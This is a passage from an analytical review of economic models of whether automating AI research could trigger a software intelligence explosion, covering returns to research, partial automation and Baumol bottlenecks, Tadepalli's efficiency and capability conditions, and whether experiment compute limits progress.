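When r is 1, the required share of spending falls from 51% to 34% if γ is 0.3, and from more than 100%, which is impossible, to 51% if γ is 0.15. If machines supplied all the research effort, the threshold that r must exceed would fall from 1 to between 0.34 and 0.51. This supports Ord's suggestion that a model with copies alone may give a lower bound.

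The second loop works only if additional copies are useful, and an experiment by the research organisation METR suggests that their value falls quickly. METR had AI agents work on a speed contest for training NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their progress with what human contributors achieved for the same money. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much less as spending rose. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop through inference is currently weak. The evidence is thin, because the curve relating the agents' progress to spending comes from a single run on one task.

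### Whether many weak researchers can replace a strong one

Like R = K A, the formula K C^γ implies that enough copies of a model can make up for any lack of ability. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the ECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, between 11 and 120 copies of the older model should do as much research as one copy of the newer one. That may be true of work that divides into many small tasks, but it is much less plausible for a problem that the older model cannot solve at all, since its copies are likely to fail in the same way.

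Epoch AI found such limits in its work on trading training compute for inference compute, which is the source of γ. Each technique it studied typically made up for about a tenfold difference in training compute, and combinations made up for a factor of perhaps 100 to 1,000. The largest savings in training compute came in tasks such as programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check answers with little compute. A model could generate a huge number of attempts and keep one that worked, so a millionfold increase in inference compute replaced a thousandfold increase in training compute. Some AI research can be checked this way, such as work to make a program run faster, but a decision about which line of research to pursue for the next year cannot.

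The METR result fits the same pattern. If a system soon runs out of improvements it can find, more copies add little, while a more capable system could add a great deal. K C^γ cannot represent this because it combines copies and capability into a single quantity, machine labour. If more machine labour stops being useful, so does greater capability.

Chan and colleagues face the same difficulty in their model of full automation. They consider one case in which software improves only by needing less compute to run, and another in which it improves only by becoming more capable. To get the same equation for both, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable". They add that the true gain could be larger, since even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. In the notation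 of Cunningham and colleagues, the assumption amounts to setting 6.5γ to 1, the bottom of the estimated range.

The same reasoning makes the count of 20 million researchers less impressive, since most of them could be the wrong kind. Whitfill acknowledged in an online discussion that the model developed with Wu also treats all labour as equally skilled and fast. Tadepalli avoids needing an exchange rate between the number of researchers and their ability by defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

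### How much research can happen at once

A research workforce may be too large to use fully, even if every researcher is excellent. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the progress. For example, two teams may discover the same algorithm and so produce only one between them.

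Jones's duplication parameter, λ, accounts for part of this problem. But even if λ is 0.5, a millionfold larger workforce makes discoveries a thousand times as fast, and the equation sets no limit on how fast a company can go by adding researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process.

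He proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the available researchers or the technology for dividing up, coordinating and combining their work. He calls the latter parallelization technology, and his example is software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. This technology limits how many researchers a laboratory can use at a given time, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

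The effect on the feedback loop depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the workforce, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, the acceleration is weaker or disappears, although automation may still raise the growth rate. Suppose the ceiling grows in proportion to A^q and the workforce has already reached it. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λq−β), so growth accelerates only if q, which nobody has measured, is larger than 1/r. In Chan and colleagues' example, r is 1.39, so q must exceed 0.72, which means each doubling of A has to raise the ceiling by at least 65%.

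In Trammell's model, therefore, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to organise them, so historical data reveal little about the ceiling. To find it, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period and recording when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

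Faster thinking would avoid some of these limits. Ten machine researchers may produce the same number of tokens as one that thinks ten times as fast, but the faster one can finish sooner when each step depends on the one before. If a project has five experiments that each take a day to plan and a day to run, and each plan depends on the previous result, one researcher finishes in ten days. Ten identical researchers also need ten days if they cannot divide the planning. A single researcher who thinks ten times as fast finishes in five and a half days. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only another half day, because the experiments still take five days to run. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but shortening each one requires faster hardware or better methods.

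Machine researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once, when machines take over from people. However, the copies would also have similar biases and make similar mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could in time train systems that differ from one another more than human colleagues do. Each system could also become a better researcher, which would speed up research without increasing the number of systems.

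## When machines can do only some research tasks

An AI system may write all the code for an experiment while a person still decides which experiment to run. Economists model this by dividing research into tasks and letting machines do some of them. The strength of the feedback depends on how many tasks machines do, and on whether extra work on those tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others.

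### A fixed share of the work

Let L be the number of human researchers and f the share of tasks that machines can do. The simplest formula for research effort multiplies the two kinds of labour together:

R = L^(1−f) (K A)^f

When f is 0, only people do research, and when f is 1, the formula becomes R = K A, the fully automated case. In between, f is the elasticity of research effort with respect to machine labour. If machines do half the tasks, a hundredfold rise in machine labour raises research effort tenfold.

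Substituting this into the idea-production function gives

g_A = δ L^(λ(1−f)) K^(λf) A^(λf−β)

With people and hardware fixed, growth accelerates if λf is larger than β, which is the same as

f × r > 1

A laboratory could reach self-sustaining acceleration without full automation. If r is 2, machines need to do just over half the tasks. If r is 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' worked example, they need to do 72%. If r is 1 or less, no share is large enough.

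Chan and colleagues expect AI systems to take over a growing share of research tasks, so that each software advance speeds up more of the work. In this formula, f then rises over time, and a loop that starts below the threshold can cross it. With their values of λ and β, each doubling of A lowers its growth rate by 19% when machines do half the tasks and raises it by 19% when they do 90%. Below the threshold, if staff and hardware keep growing, the feedback multiplies A's steady growth rate by 1/(1 − f r), which is more than three when machines do half the tasks.

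Cunningham and colleagues point out that labour is only one part of research, so the relevant share, f, is smaller than the machines' share of labour. If experiments account for half of research effort and machines do 80% of the labour, f is 0.4 and r has to exceed 2.5.

Aghion and colleagues used the same kind of formula to show that a singularity doesn't require complete automation. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in research and half in goods production, and output still becomes infinite in finite time if new ideas raise it strongly enough.

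These results depend on how easily machines can replace people in the formula. With f at 0.5, a laboratory could dismiss 99% of its researchers, run a hundred times as many machines, and do as much research as before. That is hard to believe if the researchers were doing tasks that the machines cannot do at all.

### The Baumol effect

Suppose a project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for choosing the experiment and interpreting the result. If machines write the code instantly, the project still takes five days. The laboratory works twice as fast, and no further improvement in coding will make it faster.

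The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. In the ten-day project it is 0, because extra coding cannot replace any thinking. In the formula with a fixed f it is 1. To cover the cases between, economists number the tasks i from 0 to 1, write x(i) for the amount of work done on task i, and combine the tasks as

R = [ ∫ x(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements. Extra work on the plentiful tasks still helps a little, but the scarce tasks limit total research to a finite amount, even if work on the plentiful tasks is infinite.

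Automating only some research tasks can produce a version of Baumol's cost disease. Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower sectors rises. In a laboratory, coding could become so cheap that it adds little to the cost of research, and almost all the value of research labour would lie in the tasks people still have to do.

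In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automation that stops partway raises the level of research effort without changing its long-run growth. Effort climbs towards a ceiling that depends on the number of people. Near that ceiling, the laboratory behaves like one with a larger human staff, and its progress slows if the number of people is fixed. Whitfill and Wu show that, when an essential input is fixed, avoiding this slowdown would require a negative β, meaning that discoveries make later ones so much easier that growth accelerates even with a constant number of human researchers. They consider that fairly implausible.

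Growth can continue as long as automation continues. In one case that Aghion and colleagues model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so a fixed staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. If machine labour is abundant, this has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers each year by that percentage divided by 1−σ. With σ at 0.5, automating 5% of the remaining tasks each year is equivalent to adding 10% more researchers a year. But the model takes the pace of automation as given, whereas in AI research it should depend on how quickly AI improves.

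### How weak the weak links are

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) centres his account of AI's economic effects on the tasks that people still do, which he calls "weak links". Today's desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix extremely quickly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The idea descends from the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, which he named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

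Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy, so with their σ, infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by less than a fifth.

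The calculation assumes that nobody changes tasks, even people whose work machines now do at no cost. In a laboratory, those people would move to the remaining tasks. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely productive at half the tasks, research effort doubles if nobody moves and quadruples if everyone moves to the other half. The small gains in these examples therefore understate how much a laboratory could gain from the same degree of automation.

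The case for a low σ comes from the wider economy. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review with a mean estimate of 0.3 and newer studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits because such studies also capture the replacement of workers as automation spreads to new tasks. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as should happen when an abundant input cannot easily replace scarce ones.

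None of this evidence is about AI laboratories, and nobody has measured σ between research tasks. Coey (2025) objects more generally that production functions aren't fixed. When one kind of output becomes cheap and another stays scarce, people have a strong incentive to find ways to substitute the cheap one. For instance, a laboratory short of good human judgement about experiments might have its machines write and criticise a thousand proposals where a person would have considered three. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

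In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links delay an acceleration in growth but don't necessarily prevent it. Better machines produce ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation in both research and production. In preliminary results for an economy that automates at its historical pace, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. In the slower scenario, the results are almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people permanently keep 3% of them. Present data may therefore be of little use for predicting whether machines will eventually do every task.

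Historical results suggest that productivity growth depends heavily on extending automation to new tasks. If American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for any new task, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth.

### Two requirements for acceleration

Tadepalli brings this reasoning into the feedback loop of AI research. In this October 2026 model, AI progress determines both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much task output a unit of inference compute yields). A stands for the general level of AI technology, which has no unit of its own. As A rises, the automated share f and the total machine labour X change as follows:

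f = 1 − A^(−μ)

X = c K A^η

Here c is a constant. A 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ% and increases machine labour by η%. The share left to people never reaches zero. If μ is 0.5, for example, people still do 10% of the tasks when A is 100 and 1% when A is 10,000.

On a task that machines can do, human and machine labour are interchangeable. Between tasks, σ is below 1. The laboratory assigns its people and its computing power so as to get the most research. As long as machine labour is plentiful, this means putting all the people on the tasks that machines cannot do. Each automated task then gets X/f units of labour and each human task gets L/(1−f), so research effort is

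R = [ f (X/f)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f) (L/(1−f))^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds while an automated task gets at least as much labour as a human one, that is, while f is no larger than X/(L+X). If f rises further, machine labour is spread too thinly, so some people return to tasks that machines could do, and research effort equals L + X.

With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to

R = 1 / [ f²/X + (1−f)²/L ]

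The table shows the result for one unit of human labour, which would produce one unit of research effort without any machines.

| Tasks machines can do | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 5,050 | 10,000 |

At 50% automation, ten units of machine labour already bring the laboratory close to its ceiling, and multiplying that labour by a thousand raises research effort by only about a tenth. At 90%, going from 100 units to 10,000 less than doubles research effort. The last row shows that automating more tasks can also add little by itself. With only ten units of machine labour, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because there are too few machine researchers to do the additional tasks.

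The elasticity of research effort with respect to machine labour also changes a great deal. At 90% automation, 1% more machine labour adds about 0.9% to research effort when X is 10, 0.45% when X is 100 and less than 0.01% when X is 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues recommend measuring this elasticity, but a measurement from one year could soon be out of date. They also call for research on how it changes, including which tasks laboratories choose to automate as AI improves.

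The ceiling in the last column is the research effort that unlimited machine labour would allow:

ceiling = L (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. At 90% automation, it is 10 if σ is 0, 27 if σ is 0.3, 100 if σ is 0.5 and about 370 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

To find out whether growth accelerates, write the ceiling in terms of A. Since 1−f equals A^(−μ), the ceiling is L A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort also cannot exceed the total supply of labour, L + X. Putting each limit into g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β) gives two upper bounds on growth:

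g_A ≤ δ L^λ A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β)

g_A ≤ δ (L + c K A^η)^λ A^(−β)

The bound from human bottlenecks can keep rising with A only if λμ is larger than (1−σ)β. The bound from the supply of labour can do so only if λη is larger than β. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

Together, the conditions are also sufficient. Once A is large, research effort grows in proportion to A raised to the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). If both exponents exceed β/λ, growth accelerates and A becomes infinite in finite time.

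If η is 1, the efficiency condition reduces to r > 1, as in a fully automated laboratory. Tadepalli adds a minimum speed at which automation must spread. The model therefore allows an explosion even though machines never take over the last task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. The capability condition is easier to meet when σ is closer to 1, because the remaining human tasks then hold the others back less.

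A very high value of one exponent cannot make up for a low value of the other. If λ and β are 1 and σ is 0.5, η has to exceed 1 and μ has to exceed 0.5. With η at 3 and μ at 0.4, each doubling of A brings eight times as much machine labour, but people remain the bottleneck on too many tasks. Research effort eventually grows in proportion to A^0.8, and each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 13%. With η at 0.8 and μ at 3, almost no tasks remain for people, but research effort cannot grow faster than the machine workforce, which also grows as A^0.8, so growth slows by the same 13% per doubling. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they are the only way to increase the number of machine researchers when hardware is fixed.

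The conditions describe the long run. A burst of automation can still speed up progress for a while when one of them fails.

### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Dividing by β turns each condition into a rate of return that must exceed 1. The efficiency returns are λη/β, and the capability returns are λμ/[(1−σ)β]. Nobody can measure η and μ directly, since A has no unit. But during a period of steady growth β g_A equals λ g_R, as in Jones's original model, so A drops out:

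efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share / [(1−σ) × growth of research effort]

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies. Since late 2022, that number has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold a year. The central figure for efficiency growth is 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

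The automated share is harder to observe. Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days.

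Converting a longer time horizon into a larger automated share of work requires strong assumptions. The calculation assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, that AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and that each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes. It also assumes that, above four hours, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. Each doubling of the horizon then cuts the remaining human work to 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of what it was.

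Part of the growth in horizons came from larger training runs, which an explosion driven by software alone would not have. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. The human-only share then shrinks at a continuous rate of

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 a year

where 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon. This means that software progress alone would remove about 69% of the remaining human work each year. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45. In terms of the model, a doubling of cumulative research effort raises the human ceiling about 11-fold, while it raises efficiency only about 2.1-fold.

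To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the six inputs from ranges based on published estimates.

| | Central estimate | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median capability return is well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them.

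Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws, so in this model the cost of running AI researchers is a more likely obstacle than the range of things they can do. Tadepalli concludes that a government that wanted to prevent an explosion could target efficiency. At the central estimate, it would have to lower the efficiency returns by only about 6%. That figure is hard to use, because the interval around the estimate runs from less than half the threshold to two and a half times the threshold.

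### How far to trust the estimates

The 49% is the share of cases in which both conditions hold when a computer picks inputs from chosen ranges, and different ranges or weights would change it. As Tadepalli also stresses, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong. The data also come from a time when people did most of the research, and they cover mismatched periods, with staff growth measured since late 2022 and the main efficiency figure covering April 2024 to November 2025.

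The pace of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the variation in whether a draw leads to an explosion, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Explosions occur in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The central estimate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The prices of open-weight models, adjusted for better hardware, suggest that the computing cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond falls at a rate of 1.17 a year. This is the only estimate that concerns running costs, and Tadepalli gives it half of the total weight. Training costs fell at a rate of 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for image recognition. A narrower estimate, which counts only training improvements that work equally well at every scale, is 0.09.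 Weighting all four equally would put the efficiency returns at 0.92, below the threshold, while leaving out the lowest instead would raise them to about 1.26. The returns depend just as much on the growth of research effort, which is the denominator. If research effort included computing power for experiments, it would have grown at about 1.15 a year, and the efficiency returns would be 0.8.

The evidence for the capability estimate is limited, although the estimate looks safer. The value of k comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour, k falls to 0.52 and the capability returns drop to about 1.4. Also using Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 brings the returns below 0.8. METR chose these tasks to test AI systems, not to represent a laboratory's work. They have a clear goal and automatic scoring, whereas a research project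 may last for months and have neither.

Task length is also a doubtful measure of difficulty for a machine. A senior researcher may need only an hour to decide which of two projects to drop. The model counts that decision as automated once AI can do other one-hour tasks, but it is the kind of weak link Jones describes. If AI systems remain poor at a few short but essential tasks, the time horizon could keep doubling without easing the real bottleneck. The 50% success threshold matters less than it might seem to, because METR finds the same doubling time at an 80% threshold and the calculation uses only the growth rate.

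Like earlier authors, Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, but only within a task. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count as a more efficient worker on that task. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which some other forecasts include.

The model's strongest assumption is that the exponents are constant. A fixed μ means that each doubling of A automates the same fraction of the remaining work, from the first tasks to the last. If people always had to do 3% of the tasks, research effort could never exceed about 1,100 times what the human staff could do alone if σ is 0.5, or about 150 times if σ is 0.3. Either limit would allow a very large acceleration before progress slows. If machines instead took over all the tasks, this limit would no longer apply, and Tadepalli says the model is unsuited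 to that case.

β may not stay constant either. Aghion and colleagues distinguish between two reasons why ideas get harder to find. People need ever longer to learn what others have already discovered, a burden that AI systems might largely escape. But the easiest discoveries may also run out, and a better researcher cannot change that. If the first reason explains much of β, estimates from human research make both returns look too low for machines.

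η and μ also need not stay in a fixed proportion. In the model, every advance in A improves efficiency and capability together at set rates. But a laboratory that found its machine researchers too expensive to run could put more effort into making them cheaper and less into widening what they can do. When capability returns are far above efficiency returns, this shift could raise efficiency returns, so the model may understate how far a laboratory can work around its bottleneck.

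## Whether computing power for experiments holds progress back

Machines that could do every research task would still need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli models only the computing power that runs machine researchers, but acknowledges that a shortage of it for experiments could also hold back progress. If the supply of chips is fixed, that shortage might stop an acceleration no matter how many machine researchers a laboratory can run.

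### What laboratories spend on experiments

AI companies spend most of their computing budget for research and development (R&D) on work other than the final training runs that produce their released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

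| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest pays for experiments, but also for generating training data and training models that the companies never release. These are shares of spending, and a dollar probably buys less computation during experiments, because chips sit idle between runs and some jobs fail. Even so, the rest of OpenAI's R&D compute budget could have paid for all its final runs about nine times over, or for some 900 tests that each cost a hundredth as much as those runs combined. Whether that is a lot depends on how large a test has to be to give a reliable answer.

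### The ceiling on research effort

Let L now be all research labour, human and machine, and let L and experiment compute, E, both start at 1. The constant-elasticity (CES) function, which the previous section used to combine research tasks, can also combine these two inputs:

R = [α E^ρ + (1−α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of experiments, and ρ = (σ−1)/σ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If labour then grows without limit while experiment compute stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and research effort approaches

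ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 32 (2^5) times the starting level. The table shows how quickly research effort approaches it.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

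The ceilings also depend on the weights. If a company divides its budget well, each input's weight equals its share of spending at the start. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With weights of one-third for labour and two-thirds for experiments, the three ceilings fall from 32, 4 and 2 to 7.6, 2.3 and 1.5.

As in the previous section, progress slows near the ceiling. If A also starts at 1, its growth rate as a multiple of its initial rate is R^λ A^(−β). Since R cannot exceed the ceiling, growth must return to its initial rate by the time A reaches the ceiling raised to the power r. With r at 1, A can improve at most 32-fold, fourfold or twofold before that happens, depending on the ceiling. With r at 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the limits are about 124-fold, sevenfold and 2.6-fold. A compute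 bottleneck therefore leaves room for a large burst of progress if σ is only slightly below 1.

When σ = 1, there is no ceiling, but labour contributes only in proportion to its weight. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires an r above 2 if labour and experiments have equal weights, and above 3 if experiments have a weight of two-thirds. When σ is above 1, machine labour can replace experiments well enough that an r above 1 suffices.

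A laboratory could also raise the ceiling by moving chips from other uses to experiments, but it can do this only once. If half its chips already run experiments, moving the rest would at most double the ceiling.

### What wages and compute prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the amount of research it wanted. Its compute per employee should then follow

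ln(E/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

where w is the cost of an employee and p the price of a unit of computation. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff, a company doubles its compute per employee when σ is 1. When σ is 0, it changes nothing, because additional experiments are useless without more people.

The regression gave a σ of 2.58. Each halving of the relative price of compute went with a roughly sixfold rise in compute per employee, so companies spent a larger share of their research money on compute as it got cheaper, as expected if compute can easily replace labour. In that case, compute for experiments would not limit an explosion, and r alone would determine whether one happens.

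Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need tests close in size to the largest training runs. They replaced E in the CES function with the number of such tests a company can afford, which is proportional to E/T, where T is training compute. The regression equation becomes

ln(E/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T

Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't replace the experiments with people. This version gave a σ of −0.10.

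A negative σ makes no economic sense, because it would mean that companies use less compute relative to labour when compute gets cheaper. But the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu interpret the estimate as a sign that labour and frontier-scale experiments are nearly perfect complements. If they are, adding machine researchers to a laboratory that lacks the compute for more experiments would achieve almost nothing.

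The two versions continued to disagree when Whitfill and Wu changed the data:

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last row matters because chip rental prices leave out better algorithms, which can also make an experiment cheaper, so the right price of compute is debatable. Whitfill and Wu describe the adjusted results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling is about 325 times the starting level, far less restrictive than the one implied by the estimate for frontier-scale experiments. Given the standard error of 0.10, σ could also be slightly above 1.

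The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio varied. The frontier-scale estimate is especially vulnerable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the quantity that matters most. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The regression also uses training compute to explain a figure that they calculated from training compute.

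Even the 2024 ratio of research to training compute spending is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the reported $1 billion for research was only part of the cost, because OpenAI spread the cost over several years in its accounts. If OpenAI spread it over two years, it spent $2 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training. Nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes research compute from training compute.

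The staff numbers also include people in operations and product teams, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the regressions have fewer than 30 observations. Companies may also have bought more compute because larger models had become more valuable, whatever the price of chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such influences by using local wages for skilled workers to predict what each company had to pay. The resulting estimates, 2.77 and 0.13, were close to the originals, but this method cannot correct for flaws in the data on research compute.

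Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The raw-compute version depends less on doubtful data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI systems supplying the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. σ is low if doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot.

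### Why the ceiling might be high

Tom Davidson had answered the compute objection a few months earlier in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The debate then relied on estimates from other industries, which put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. With equal weights, these values give ceilings from about 2 to 100. Epoch AI had cited a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The formula above is consistent with this conclusion if r is 1, since it then allows at most a sixfold improvement before growth returns to its original rate.

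Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas full automation could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution between labour and capital, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the more plentiful input, but machine researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

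The estimates also count workers without considering how able or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Better researchers can get more out of the same chips by choosing better ideas, designing more informative tests and stopping failed runs early. They can also run smaller experiments, make the code faster, or improve the software that lets a trained model use tools. A laboratory has more such options than a washing-machine factory does, and Davidson argues that only one has to work, because the laboratory can concentrate on whichever depends least on compute.

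Based on these possibilities and conversations with AI researchers, Davidson judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. These estimates rest on judgement about what abundant labour could do, not on measurement, and Davidson accepts that a skeptic could believe the ceiling is low.

Forethought's note concludes that compute bottlenecks are unlikely to block an explosion early on, because values of ρ in this range give similar results until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The results are less similar than this suggests, since a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort 32-fold at a ρ of 0 but only tenfold at −0.2. A tenfold rise would still transform the pace of research. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means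 a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (A × T) in under a year without more hardware.

### Whether experiments must grow with the frontier

Davidson also questions whether the number of experiments is fixed at all. More efficient algorithms let the same chips train more models to a given standard. If A doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many such experiments as well as twice as many machine researchers. With K as inference compute and F as the CES function, research effort is then

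R = F(A E, A K) = A F(E, K)

because doubling both inputs doubles the result. Research effort is again proportional to A, as it was in the model without experiments, and self-sustaining acceleration requires only that r exceed 1, even if σ is far below 1. This assumes that algorithmic progress reduces the cost of training and of running models at the same rate. If training costs fall more slowly, experiments will again become the bottleneck.

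A skeptic can reply that researchers need to know what works in the best models, which also improve as A rises. Suppose a useful test has to be a hundredth of the size of a frontier training run, measured in effective compute. When A doubles, the laboratory has twice as much effective compute for experiments, but each test needs twice as much too. The number of tests is proportional to

(A E)/(A T) = E/T

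and A cancels out. On fixed hardware the laboratory can never run more of them, so the ceiling returns. This is the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's frontier-scale version.

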